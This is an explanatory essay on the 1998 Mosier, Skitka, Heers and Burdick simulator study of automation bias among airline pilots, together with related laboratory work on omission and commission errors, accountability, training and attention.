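# Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998) on automation bias in airline cockpits

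## Why cockpit automation raised the question, and what "automation bias" means

Automation bias is using automated cues as a shortcut instead of carefully seeking information, which leads to errors when the cues are wrong or missing. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick published a simulator experiment on it, with airline pilots as participants, in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*. Writers on human oversight of AI now cite the paper, but its original concern was narrower. Airlines were installing more computers in cockpits, partly to reduce human error, and the computers seemed to create openings for a new kind of error.

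### The pilot's job in a glass cockpit

A glass cockpit is a flight deck in which computer screens and flight management computers replace most separate dials. According to the 1990 account *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, half a dozen cathode ray tubes replaced hundreds of gauges, and the computers took over many of the crew's functions. Designers also wanted the computer to correct malfunctions or identify them for the crew.

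Pilots now program the route into the flight management system, which can then guide the aircraft from take-off to landing. During the flight they select its modes, monitor it, and cross-check its output against other displays. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, described this cross-checking as a search for consistency, in which the engine readings should fit the phase of flight and the navigation display should match the route the crew meant to fly. In cloud or darkness, pilots often can't settle a doubt by looking outside, so they rely mostly on whether the instruments agree with one another.

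Mosier's example of a failed check is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. The pilots apparently wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode their setting of "–33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The two set-ups look very similar on the panel. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate until it hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The crash shows how much can depend on one comparison between displays, but it is not a clear case of automation bias, because the crew confused two modes and the automation followed their setting.

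By the mid-1990s regulators were worried too. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), written by a team at the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), begins with the crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people in April 1994. The crew and the autopilot had been making opposing control inputs. The report adds that other accidents and incidents showed the problem was not confined to one manufacturer, operator or region.

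Researchers also had pilots' own accounts of things that went wrong, which crews send to NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) described how NASA asked further questions of pilots of advanced aircraft who had filed such reports, including questions about complacency. Segal (1994) explained in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* that pilots report voluntarily and some hardly know the system exists, so the database gives only a lower limit on how often something happens, not the true rate. Reports also can't show what the same crew would have done without the automation, so researchers need an experiment to find that out.

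### The 1992 checklist study

Mosier had a first version of such an experiment by 1992, based on a simulation that her NASA colleagues Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani had designed to test electronic checklists. A checklist lists the steps a crew follows to confirm that the aircraft is in the right state or to handle an emergency. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared two computerized versions with paper. With the "manual-sensed" list, a pilot touched each item on a screen and the system then verified it. If the pilot touched "flaps 25", for example, the system checked whether the flaps were at 25 degrees. The "automatic-sensed" list scanned the aircraft as soon as the crew called it up, showed the completed items in green, and left the rest to the crew. It could sense about 70% of the items.

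The crews flew several short trips in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. On the last one, just after take-off from San Francisco, a fire warning sounded and its light came on for nine seconds. Nothing else indicated a fire. Both engines had lost performance, but the right one was much worse, with very little thrust and very low readings, so shutting down the left engine was a mistake.

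Later writers usually report that 75% of those with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper. These percentages count crews, not individual pilots. Segal, who worked from the videotapes of the same simulation, describes twelve two-pilot crews, four to each checklist. One of the four paper crews shut down the left engine, which accounts for the 25%. Five of the eight crews with an electronic checklist did the same, so the 75% must be three of the four with the automatic-sensed list, which leaves two of the four with the manual-sensed list.

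With numbers this small, the gap is weak evidence. Suppose the checklist made no difference, and four of the eight crews in the paper and automatic groups were going to make the mistake anyway. There are 70 ways to distribute those four crews over the eight places, and 34 of them give a split at least as uneven as three to one, in either direction. Chance alone would produce such a result almost half the time.

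Segal also pointed out that Mosier had not analyzed the findings with rigorous statistics and had looked only at what the crews said to each other. All twelve crews landed safely, and an experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit throughout rated the automatic-sensed crews highest on communication and decision making, in contrast to Mosier's findings. This observer gave them 4.3 out of 5, against 3.88 for crews using the paper list and 3.83 for those using the manual-sensed list.

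The study did suggest how the mistake happens. Every crew had the same warning and engine readings, but the crews that kept both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) concluded that a checklist discourages information gathering when it leads crews to judge the state of the aircraft from the list instead of from the aircraft's own systems. They said the same of crews who carried out the steps from memory. At this stage, the argument applied to any procedure that had become automatic, whether a computer performed the automatic part or the pilot did it from memory.

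### The definition

The wider claim about people and machines came out of a partnership between NASA Ames and the University of Illinois at Chicago. Mosier, an organizational psychologist who had also worked as a flight attendant, came to aviation research through an internship at Ames, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Fellow Profile* of her. She became a senior research scientist at Ames and later a professor at San Francisco State University. Skitka ran the research group in Chicago and, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, described four years of close collaboration with Mosier on the subject. Burdick published with the group in 1996 and was at Ames by 2000, when Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* reported on a later experiment. Heers had been part of the work since at least 1994. Ames had the simulators and could recruit airline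 pilots, while Chicago had undergraduates, who used a desktop program from Ames that imitated an airliner's tracking and monitoring tasks.

Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias in a 1996 book chapter, *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*, and repeated the definition with Heers and Burdick in 1998. The term means the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, here something like "if there were a problem, the computer would tell me". The definition concerns decision aids, which alert a person to events or recommend what to do, but leave the action to the person.

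An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the automation did not report it. Many airliners have an engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), which displays engine readings and warning messages. Suppose the oil pressure in one engine starts to fall, and a fault keeps the EICAS from displaying a warning. The screen still shows the falling pressure, but the pilots do not read it because they are waiting for a message.

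A commission error occurs when a pilot follows a wrong automated directive or warning, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it. For example, the EICAS shows a fire warning for an engine whose temperature and thrust are normal, and the pilot shuts the engine down. The pilot may not have looked at the other readings, or may have looked and trusted the warning more. The definition covers both failures, although they are quite different and probably need different remedies.

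In the 1998 paper, "automation bias" refers to the errors, but Mosier's 2009 restatement applies the term to the flawed decision process behind them. Under the 2009 definition, a pilot who obeys a correct warning without checking it also shows the bias, but nobody notices because nothing goes wrong. An experimenter who counts errors therefore detects the bias only when the automation fails.

### Three proposed causes

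Mosier and Skitka's group proposed three reasons why a trained person would do this. One is that people want to save mental effort. They rarely gather all the information they could, and a decision aid that is nearly always right makes it easy to stop looking. Skitka's report compares reliance on automation with other rules of thumb, which also work well until people apply them where they do not fit.

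People may also see the machine as an authority. A flight computer holds more data than the pilot and calculates faster, and a pilot who has often seen it be right may treat its instructions as orders from an expert. On this account, the pilot can know what the other instruments show and still defer to the computer.

The remaining explanation comes from research on groups, where people often try less hard because someone else shares the job. If pilots treat the automation as another crew member, they may leave some of the monitoring to it. In one experiment, Skitka's group asked participants whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges.

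All three causes could be at work in one pilot, but they lead to different expectations. If saving effort is the main cause, most people who commit commission errors should not have seen the contrary evidence, and showing it to them should help. If authority is the main cause, showing them the evidence should help much less. If shared responsibility is the main cause, a second human pilot may just be one more party to rely on. The group later tried to distinguish these causes in laboratory experiments.

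### When an error counts

An error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that the automation was wrong or had missed a problem. A pilot who has a fire warning and no other instrument to consult is sensible to act on it. If the warning is false, the warning system is at fault, and the error isn't evidence of how the pilot makes decisions. Failing to notice a malfunction that no display shows isn't automation bias either.

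In the laboratory, it is easy to ensure that participants have evidence against the automated aid. Skitka's group told participants that the aid could be wrong or miss events, and that the other instruments were always accurate. Anyone who followed the aid against the instruments therefore made a mistake by the rules of the task. In real cockpits, gauges fail too, and the evidence may be hard to reach. Mosier complained in 2009 that designers of decision aids often bury the data pilots would need to check them. A pilot who misses a reading three menus down technically had contrary evidence available, but the display could equally be to blame. The definition of automation bias does not say how easy the evidence must be to find, which matters a good deal when using an error count to judge a pilot.

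### How it differs from complacency

Automation complacency is an older, closely related idea. It means that people detect malfunctions less well when a task is automated than when they do it by hand. Typically, the person has to catch the automation's failures while other work competes for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, affects both novices and experts, and can't be overcome by simple practice. They linked automation bias to imperfect decision aids and to errors of both omission and commission.

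Automation bias differs most clearly from complacency in commission errors. Complacency is a failure to notice, whereas a person who shuts down a healthy engine has noticed something and acted on it. The two are much harder to tell apart in omission errors. A pilot who misses falling oil pressure because no message appeared could be showing automation bias or complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

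Skitka's report adds some confusion by using "complacency" to mean a general slackness that people might show with or without a machine. She asked whether omission errors were anything more than that, since people miss things on dull monitoring tasks anyway. Answering this requires giving the same events to people who have no aid and counting how many they miss, which the Chicago group later did.

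### Why accountability might help

If pilots skip checks because checking is tiresome and the responsibility seems to lie partly elsewhere, one obvious remedy is to make them accountable, which in this research means making them expect to justify their performance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found in the 1980s that accountability reduced some biases in judgment and led people to think in more complex ways. It could do the same for people working with decision aids. Someone who must later explain why they shut down an engine has a reason to look for evidence beyond the warning, and will find it harder to attribute the decision to the computer.

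The group first paired automation with accountability four years before the pilot paper, in *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994). Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, presented accountability as a "debiasing" intervention and tried it with two different populations. An experimenter can assign accountability by telling people that they will have to explain themselves, but people may also feel accountable without being told. Airline pilots already answer for their aircraft, so it was uncertain how much an experimenter's instructions could add.

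## The 1998 simulator experiment with airline pilots

*Automation Bias* describes an experiment on whether accountability could make airline pilots check their automation. Pilots who were used to glass cockpits flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed while other displays showed the true state of the aircraft. The experimenters held some pilots accountable and not others, to compare the two groups.

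The simulated route ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five indicators besides an EICAS message would reveal an engine fire, so the pilots knew what else to check before shutting down an engine.

Each pilot flew alone, whereas an airliner normally has two pilots who divide the work and check each other. The pilots in the experiment had to do every task themselves and had nobody to ask whether the engine seemed to be on fire, so their error rates may not carry over to a normal crew. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, compare the results with those of a later experiment on two-person crews.

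### Three failures without a warning

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey list four failures that the experimenters planted. In three of them, the automation did something wrong and gave no warning.

In one failure, the automation incorrectly loaded an altitude clearance, so the aircraft would have flown to the wrong height. An altitude clearance is an instruction from air traffic control to fly at a certain height. A pilot could catch the error by comparing the selected altitude on the display with the one in the clearance.

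The automation also failed to carry out a commanded heading change. Pilots could see this on the heading display, which did not settle on the new heading. In the remaining case, the automation loaded the wrong radio frequency, and a pilot could find the mistake by comparing the radio display with the frequency the controller had given.

Each of these checks is a single comparison that takes a few seconds, but the pilots still missed about 55% of the failures overall.

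A 55% average could mean that pilots missed each failure 55% of the time, or that they missed the altitude 35% of the time, the heading 40% and the frequency 90%. The second pattern would be much less alarming. A wrong altitude or heading can put an aircraft in another's path, while a wrong frequency is a nuisance that pilots usually notice when the controller doesn't answer. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), Parasuraman and Manzey list the perceived criticality of an event as one factor that affects automation bias. If pilots watch the dangerous items more closely, they are dividing their attention sensibly, and a single rate for all three events makes them look more careless than they are.

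It is also hard to say how many of these misses the automation caused, because the experiment apparently had no group of pilots who did the same tasks by hand. Skitka's group later made that comparison with students. Pilots who set altitudes and tune radios themselves also make mistakes and overlook some of them. If they would have missed half of such errors, the automation added very little, but if they would have missed one in twenty, it accounts for nearly all of the 55%.

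The failures were also much more frequent than in airline service, where a pilot may go many flights without seeing one. Several failures on a short trip, in front of experimenters, ought to make pilots suspicious, so pilots on an ordinary flight might miss more than 55% of failures.

Another problem with calling these misses automation bias is that a decision aid leaves the action to the person, whereas in these three events the automation had taken over the action and performed it badly. The experimenters counted how often pilots failed to catch a malfunction in an automated task, which is very close to what complacency researchers measure. The fire warning is a much clearer example of a decision aid giving bad advice.

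### The false fire warning

During the flight, the EICAS displayed an engine fire message. Every pilot shut the engine down, although it was working normally and none of the other indicators supported the message.

Parasuraman and Manzey and the 2017 NASA report both give this result for all of the pilots, whereas Aviation Today wrote "virtually all". The magazine's wording may be loose, or it may also cover the later crew experiment, in which two crews left the engine running. One exception would make little difference to the argument.

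On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine on. Aviation Today presented these answers as plainly contradicting what the pilots had done.

However, about 67% of the pilots recalled at least one confirming sign of fire that had not been there. Mosier and her colleagues called this "phantom memory". As these pilots remembered it, the shutdown was consistent with their belief that a second sign is needed.

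The questionnaire answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. The experimenters told the pilots before the flight that there were five other indicators, and asked them afterwards whether one message was enough. Most people could work out the expected answer. The pilots may well have believed it, but their answers don't show that they had it in mind when the warning appeared.

Phantom memory could arise in two ways. A pilot who expects a fire may misread the engine displays and shut the engine down because of that mistake. Or the pilot may hardly look at the displays, shut the engine down, and later fill in the missing evidence when someone asks for reasons. In 2017, Mosier and colleagues leaned towards the first account and compared it with other cases in which people see what they expect. They also noted that the two later crews who kept their engine available knew that no other signs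 were present. This fits both accounts equally well, since crews who had looked properly would have no gap in their memory to fill.

The remedy depends on whether pilots misread the engine displays or never looked at them. Displays that are harder to misread would help in the first case, but pilots who never look first need a reason to do so. Pilots' recollections can't establish which happened, because the accuracy of those recollections is in doubt. A recording of where the pilots looked between the warning and the shutdown would have been much better evidence, though even that could not show whether they took in what they looked at.

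For the same reason, it is hard to tell which kind of commission error the pilots made. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people never consult the contrary evidence, and strong when they know of it and follow the automation anyway. The two-thirds of pilots with phantom memories were apparently unaware of any contradiction by the time they described their decision, so they are poor examples of the strong form. The other third may include pilots who knew that no other instrument supported the message and obeyed it anyway, as well as pilots who never checked and did not claim to have. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pilots acted on a false warning, but much weaker evidence that they knowingly trusted the computer over their other instruments.

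### Was the shutdown unreasonable?

A pilot who sees a fire warning can be wrong in two ways, and one is usually far worse than the other. Stopping a healthy engine costs thrust and probably means a diversion. Ignoring a real fire can destroy the aircraft. It makes sense to stop the engine when

*p* × (cost of ignoring a real fire) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of stopping a healthy engine),

where *p* is the probability that the engine really is on fire.

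Warnings of rare events are often false even when the detector is excellent. Gadala's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias* (2017), repeats Parasuraman's example of a detector that catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm in 1% of the cases where nothing is wrong. If the event occurs once in a thousand cases, only about one alarm in eleven is real. Even then, a pilot should stop the engine after a fire warning if ignoring a real fire would be more than ten times as bad as stopping a healthy engine, and most pilots would probably say it is.

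The missing signs greatly change this calculation. If a real fire left all five of the other indicators normal only one time in twenty, while a healthy engine always did, the odds of a fire would fall from one in ten to one in two hundred. The shutdown would then make sense only if ignoring a fire were more than two hundred times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the experimenters were right to care about the other indicators. They also show that whether the shutdown was an error depends on how bad each mistake would be, which the experiment did not measure. The harm from losing an engine also varies, since an aircraft with two engines loses half its thrust and one with four loses a quarter.

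The pilots could also have checked the other indicators before deciding. This takes little time, and their failure to do it is the strongest reason for criticizing them. But delay can also be dangerous. Mosier and colleagues describe American Airlines flight 1400, which had an engine fire while climbing out of St. Louis in September 2007. The crew interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were returning to the airport. US accident investigators concluded that the delay in critical steps, including shutting off fuel to the burning engine, contributed to a series of further failures. Airlines have good reason to want crews to act quickly on a fire warning, even if they sometimes act on a false one.

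Training may have had a similar effect. Rules may require pilots to put some automated warnings, such as those about nearby terrain or a possible collision, ahead of other information. A pilot who obeys one of these without checking is doing the job correctly. Mosier and colleagues do not list engine-fire messages among these warnings, but pilots who have learned to obey some alerts at once could easily do the same with others.

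The simulator itself could encourage this. Pilots regularly practice emergency procedures in simulators, as *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* points out, and they don't experience a simulated emergency as life-threatening, because someone can reset the simulator. In training, a fire warning is normally a cue to demonstrate the fire procedure. The 1998 pilots may have treated it that way and shut down the engine with less thought than they would have given it in the air. But they were also free of the fear that makes it hard to think in a real emergency, so they should have found it easier to check the warning.

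A different experiment could have helped separate these explanations by giving some pilots the same false report from a person, such as a flight attendant who believed an engine was burning. If they had all stopped the engine on the attendant's word too, the threat of fire would explain the result better than automation would. Skitka is right that a commission error, as the team defined it, can only occur when there is an automated aid, but researchers can still compare bad advice from a computer with bad advice from elsewhere. Because the only false warning in the 1998 experiment was about fire, the experiment can't show whether pilots would also follow a wrong recommendation about something less frightening, such as fuel or a route.

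### How much a rate of 100% establishes

When every pilot in a small sample shuts down the engine, the true rate of shutdown among such pilots could still be well below 100%. If that rate is *r*, the chance that all *n* pilots in a sample shut down the engine is *r*ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *r* is approximately 1 − 3/*n*, which serves as a 95% lower limit for the true rate.

Neither the abstract of the 1998 paper nor the 2017 NASA report gives the number of pilots, but for samples of a plausible size, the limit is 80% for 15 pilots, 85% for 20 and 88% for 25. Even with 25 pilots, the result is compatible with about one in eight airline pilots leaving the engine running. The error rate would still be very high, and chance is a poor explanation for it. But a safety engineer would want to know about the pilots who left the engine running, because they might be doing something that others could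 learn.

The limit also accounts only for chance in which pilots were sampled. It assumes that the participants resembled airline pilots in general, and it applies only to this warning, in this simulator, with one person in the cockpit. Testing more pilots in the same scenario would have raised the limit, but it would not have shown whether they would behave the same way in other scenarios.

### Accountability

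The demand for accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. The experimenters had planned this comparison in advance, and Tetlock's work on accountability had led people to hope for an effect.

Mosier and colleagues also ran a post hoc analysis, which they had not planned the experiment around. They found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues, and less likely to make errors, than pilots who did not feel this way.

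Because every pilot shut down the healthy engine, that event can't explain why those who felt accountable made fewer errors. Their advantage must have come from the three silent failures, so the finding concerns omission errors. It gives no reason to think that a sense of accountability protects pilots against a false warning.

Even for omission errors, the cause is uncertain. Feeling accountable might make a pilot check more. But conscientious pilots might both check more and say they feel accountable, in which case persuading other pilots to feel accountable would achieve little. If the question came after the flight, pilots who knew they had caught several failures might also have been readier to describe themselves as responsible. The experimenters could assign the demand for accountability to some pilots and not others, which would have ruled out such explanations, but this stronger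 design found no effect. They found a link only with the feeling of accountability, which they could not assign.

A study this small could easily miss a real benefit of assigned accountability. Suppose there were twelve pilots in each group, and eight of those without assigned accountability missed a particular failure, compared with four of those with it. Accountability would have halved the misses, but if it made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 22% of the time, so the result would not be statistically significant. Assigned accountability may also have added little to the responsibility that airline pilots already carry.

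Burdick and colleagues had also linked their 1996 results to subjects who saw themselves as accountable. This is weak confirmation, because it comes from the same team and may rest partly on the same flights.

Later retellings have simplified the result, including one by Mosier herself. In 2017, Mosier and colleagues wrote that imposing accountability reduces many biases in decision making, including automation bias, and cited the 1998 finding that pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors. They did not mention that imposing accountability had failed to reduce errors in the same experiment. They had other studies to cite in support of imposed accountability, but the pilot experiment is, if anything, evidence against it.

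### Experience

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. They contrast this with a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to follow an AI system's recommendation.

The two findings can both be true because they concern different errors. Experts have more knowledge with which to recognize a bad recommendation. When the automation gives no recommendation, detecting a problem depends on whether they check for themselves, and years of reliable automation give them little reason to check. Gadala cites the 1998 paper for the idea that experience with a highly reliable aid can make people less responsive to it, and distinguishes this from experience with the task itself.

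Airline pilots gain both kinds of experience together, because every hour in a glass cockpit teaches them more about flying and also gives them another hour in which the automation worked. Older pilots may also differ from younger ones in other ways, such as eyesight or the aircraft they first trained on. To find out which of these matters, researchers would need to compare pilots who have one kind of experience without the other, such as veterans who have just moved from aircraft with conventional dials and younger pilots who have flown only with screens.

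## Laboratory experiments that tested the explanation

Skitka's group supplied the comparison that the 1998 experiment lacked, by testing 80 undergraduates with and without an automated aid. The full results are in Skitka's report to NASA, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) published the study as *Does automation bias decision-making?*

### What the aid gained and what it cost

Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. The most demanding task was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. Students also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. If nobody responded to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

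Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, silent about six and wrong about six. The students with the aid knew it could fail.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18, so the aid caused nearly all of the misses. General slackness, which Skitka had considered as an explanation, would have affected both groups. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, and nearly half of them followed at least five.

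Even so, the aided students did better overall. They handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for the others. Their total breaks down as

83.03 (aid right) + 3.56 (aid silent) + 2.08 (aid wrong) = 88.67.

The unaided students handled 71.85 of the 88 ordinary events correctly, and 11.83 of the other twelve. The aid therefore gained 11.18 events where it worked and lost 6.19 where it failed. That is a gain of about 0.127 for each event on which it was right and a loss of about 0.516 for each one on which it failed. If *f* is the share of events on which the aid fails, the benefit disappears when

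0.127 × (1 − *f*) = 0.516 × *f*,

which gives an *f* of about 20%. The actual share was 12%, so the aid could have failed quite a bit more often before the students would have been better off without it.

This estimate assumes that students would behave the same way with a worse aid, although they would probably check it more. It also gives every event equal weight. If a mistake on one of the twelve failures mattered 1.8 times as much as one on an ordinary event, the benefit would have disappeared even at 12%. In a cockpit, the ratio could be much larger.

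The unaided students got 99% of the twelve special events right but only 82% of the ordinary ones, which is also slightly odd. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because any response to a silent event counted as noticing it, even the wrong button, while ordinary events required the correct response. Using the unaided students' overall accuracy for every kind of event moves the break-even point to about 23%.

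According to the abstract of the 1999 article, participants without automation "out-performed" those with the aid on a monitoring task. They did so on the six events that the aid failed to flag, but participants with the aid did better across all 100 events combined. Aviation Today also reported the high error rates and left out the aided students' better total. A reader of either account would probably conclude that the aid did more harm than good.

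The students underestimated how reliable the aid was. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This fits the idea that people share responsibility with a machine, but the students answered after the trials and may have been describing what they had done.

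Students with higher estimates of how often the aid gave bad directives made fewer errors. Skitka states the reverse in the discussion, apparently by treating a high estimate of failures as a sign of trust.

### Accountability, a second person, training and prompts

Assigned accountability had no significant effect on the pilots in the 1998 study. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability again with 181 people who were not pilots and published the results in 2000. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors. The larger sample made an effect easier to detect, and the participants did not already have an airline pilot's responsibilities.

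A second person is another obvious safeguard. Skitka's group recruited 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs made about as many errors of each kind as students working alone.

Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six silent events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more than that. Each student may have relied on the other or on the aid to catch the events, but the multiplication problems could also have kept the second student from watching properly.

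The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others learned that they *must*. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

Only the training about errors made a significant difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six false directives, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary training and 3.31 for those told they must verify. This reduction is useful, but the students trained about errors still followed 43% of the false directives. They had also just heard about the exact mistakes the experimenters would count, and the study did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

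Accounts of the experiment disagree about which errors the training reduced. A 1998 conference abstract reports a reduction in omission errors. The NASA report and the journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), report a reduction in commission errors and no benefit for omission errors. The NASA report gives the averages for each group, so the conference abstract is probably mistaken.

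Mosier, Skitka and other colleagues also tested 48 professional pilots in two-person crews, in a study published in 2001. The crews still showed automation bias, so a second pilot doesn't eliminate the errors. But the experiment had no pilots flying alone for comparison, according to Skitka, so it can't show whether a second pilot makes the errors less common.

### Do people fail to look, or look and discount?

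To find out which kind of commission error people make, Skitka's group used written scenarios that gave students both sides of the evidence.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft and had just heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, which differed in how often the computer and the gauges were right, from 50% to 90% of the time, and in whether an airport was near.

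A choice that followed the computer scored +1 and one that followed the gauges scored −1, so a group with no preference should average zero. The average was 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. The averages were also close to zero in a scenario about a car with engine trouble (−0.01, 69 students) and one about an overheating nuclear reactor (0.04, 61 students).

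Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight task came mainly from failing to check the gauges, because students who were given the gauge readings in a written exercise did not discount them. This argument by elimination depends on how closely the exercise resembles the flight task. The written scenarios told students exactly how reliable each source was and gave them no other tasks to do at the same time. Someone who weighs two percentages sensibly on paper might still defer to a computer when busy.

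Students also differed in ways the average does not show. In the aircraft scenario, many students' scores clustered around +0.33 or −0.33, the equivalent of following one source in 12 of the 18 choices. The group's other work also provides some evidence for deference. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the 2000 accountability study found a weak relationship between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions. In earlier work by Skitka's group, such beliefs strongly predicted obedience to a computer even though the contrary information was easy to see.

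The car and reactor scenarios suggested another possible cause, which is that students preferred to act, almost regardless of which source indicated a need to. In these scenarios, one source indicated that action was needed and the other implied that nothing was wrong. The reactor averages work out to students choosing a shutdown about 68% of the time when the computer indicated the need for one, and 69% when the gauges did.

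A preference for acting over doing nothing could explain part of the 1998 result, since pilots who believed the fire message would shut down an engine, while those who believed the other indicators would do nothing. The aid in the student flight task also recommended actions, and many of its false directives were to act when no action was needed. Skitka calls the preference an "action bias", but it may be sensible, as shutting down an engine after a doubtful fire warning may be. It was strongest when ignoring a real fault could have released radioactivity.

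### Looking without taking in

Research in Berlin provided better evidence about what people look at. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Students could check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, so the computer recorded which ones they opened.

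In the first experiment, 42 students had the aid and 14 worked without it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 accepted it, while 13 of the 14 without the aid identified that fault correctly. It made no significant difference whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair once the student agreed.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other 11 had. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, whereas those who missed it went through the readings at their normal pace, which suggests that they had not noticed a contradiction.

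The second experiment, with 88 students, tested this directly. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had not checked all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Only one knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

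Manzey and colleagues call what happened to the four students "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of them recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the display they had opened showed a flow that was much too low. These memories are very similar to the phantom memories of the 1998 pilots, but in this experiment there is a record that the students opened the display. The result makes it more plausible that some pilots looked at normal engine readings and "saw" a fire.

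Four students are a small group, and a wrong answer on a questionnaire does not prove that a student never took in the reading. The student could have read it correctly and then misremembered it because they knew the diagnosis. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked, so the questions were not too difficult.

The finding may also help explain why the "Verify" prompt and the instruction to verify had so little effect in Skitka's experiment. People can obey an instruction to check by glancing at a gauge, without considering whether its reading matches the computer's.

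### The attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that as automation keeps working, people trust it more and pay less attention to it. Usually nothing goes wrong, which teaches them that they can safely pay even less attention. An automation failure interrupts this process. In their account, reduced attention causes both omission errors and most commission errors, and few people knowingly follow the computer over better evidence.

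The second Berlin experiment supports part of the explanation. Half the students saw the aid fail at the start of their session. Two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. They kept checking the readings even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

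But the predicted effect of success did not appear. Among students who had seen no failure, six of 22 made the error after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after twenty. If each success made people more careless, more students should have made the error after twenty. The experiment gives no evidence that carelessness builds up gradually, though a few hours in a laboratory may be too short to show what happens over years in a cockpit.

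Divided attention also can't be the whole cause. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in medical tasks, such as reading heart traces, even when people had nothing else to do, so people evidently can withdraw attention from one task without turning it to another.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Checking takes time and attention, and it makes sense only when

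(chance of a failure) × (harm a check would prevent) > (cost of checking).

When automation is very reliable, it may be sensible to check it only rarely. Someone who checks at the right rate will still miss some failures because they occur between checks, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often a person should check and show that the person checked less often.

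*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this idea to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one task was automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. People with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently at first but improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse. But under the model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone did not justify checking less.

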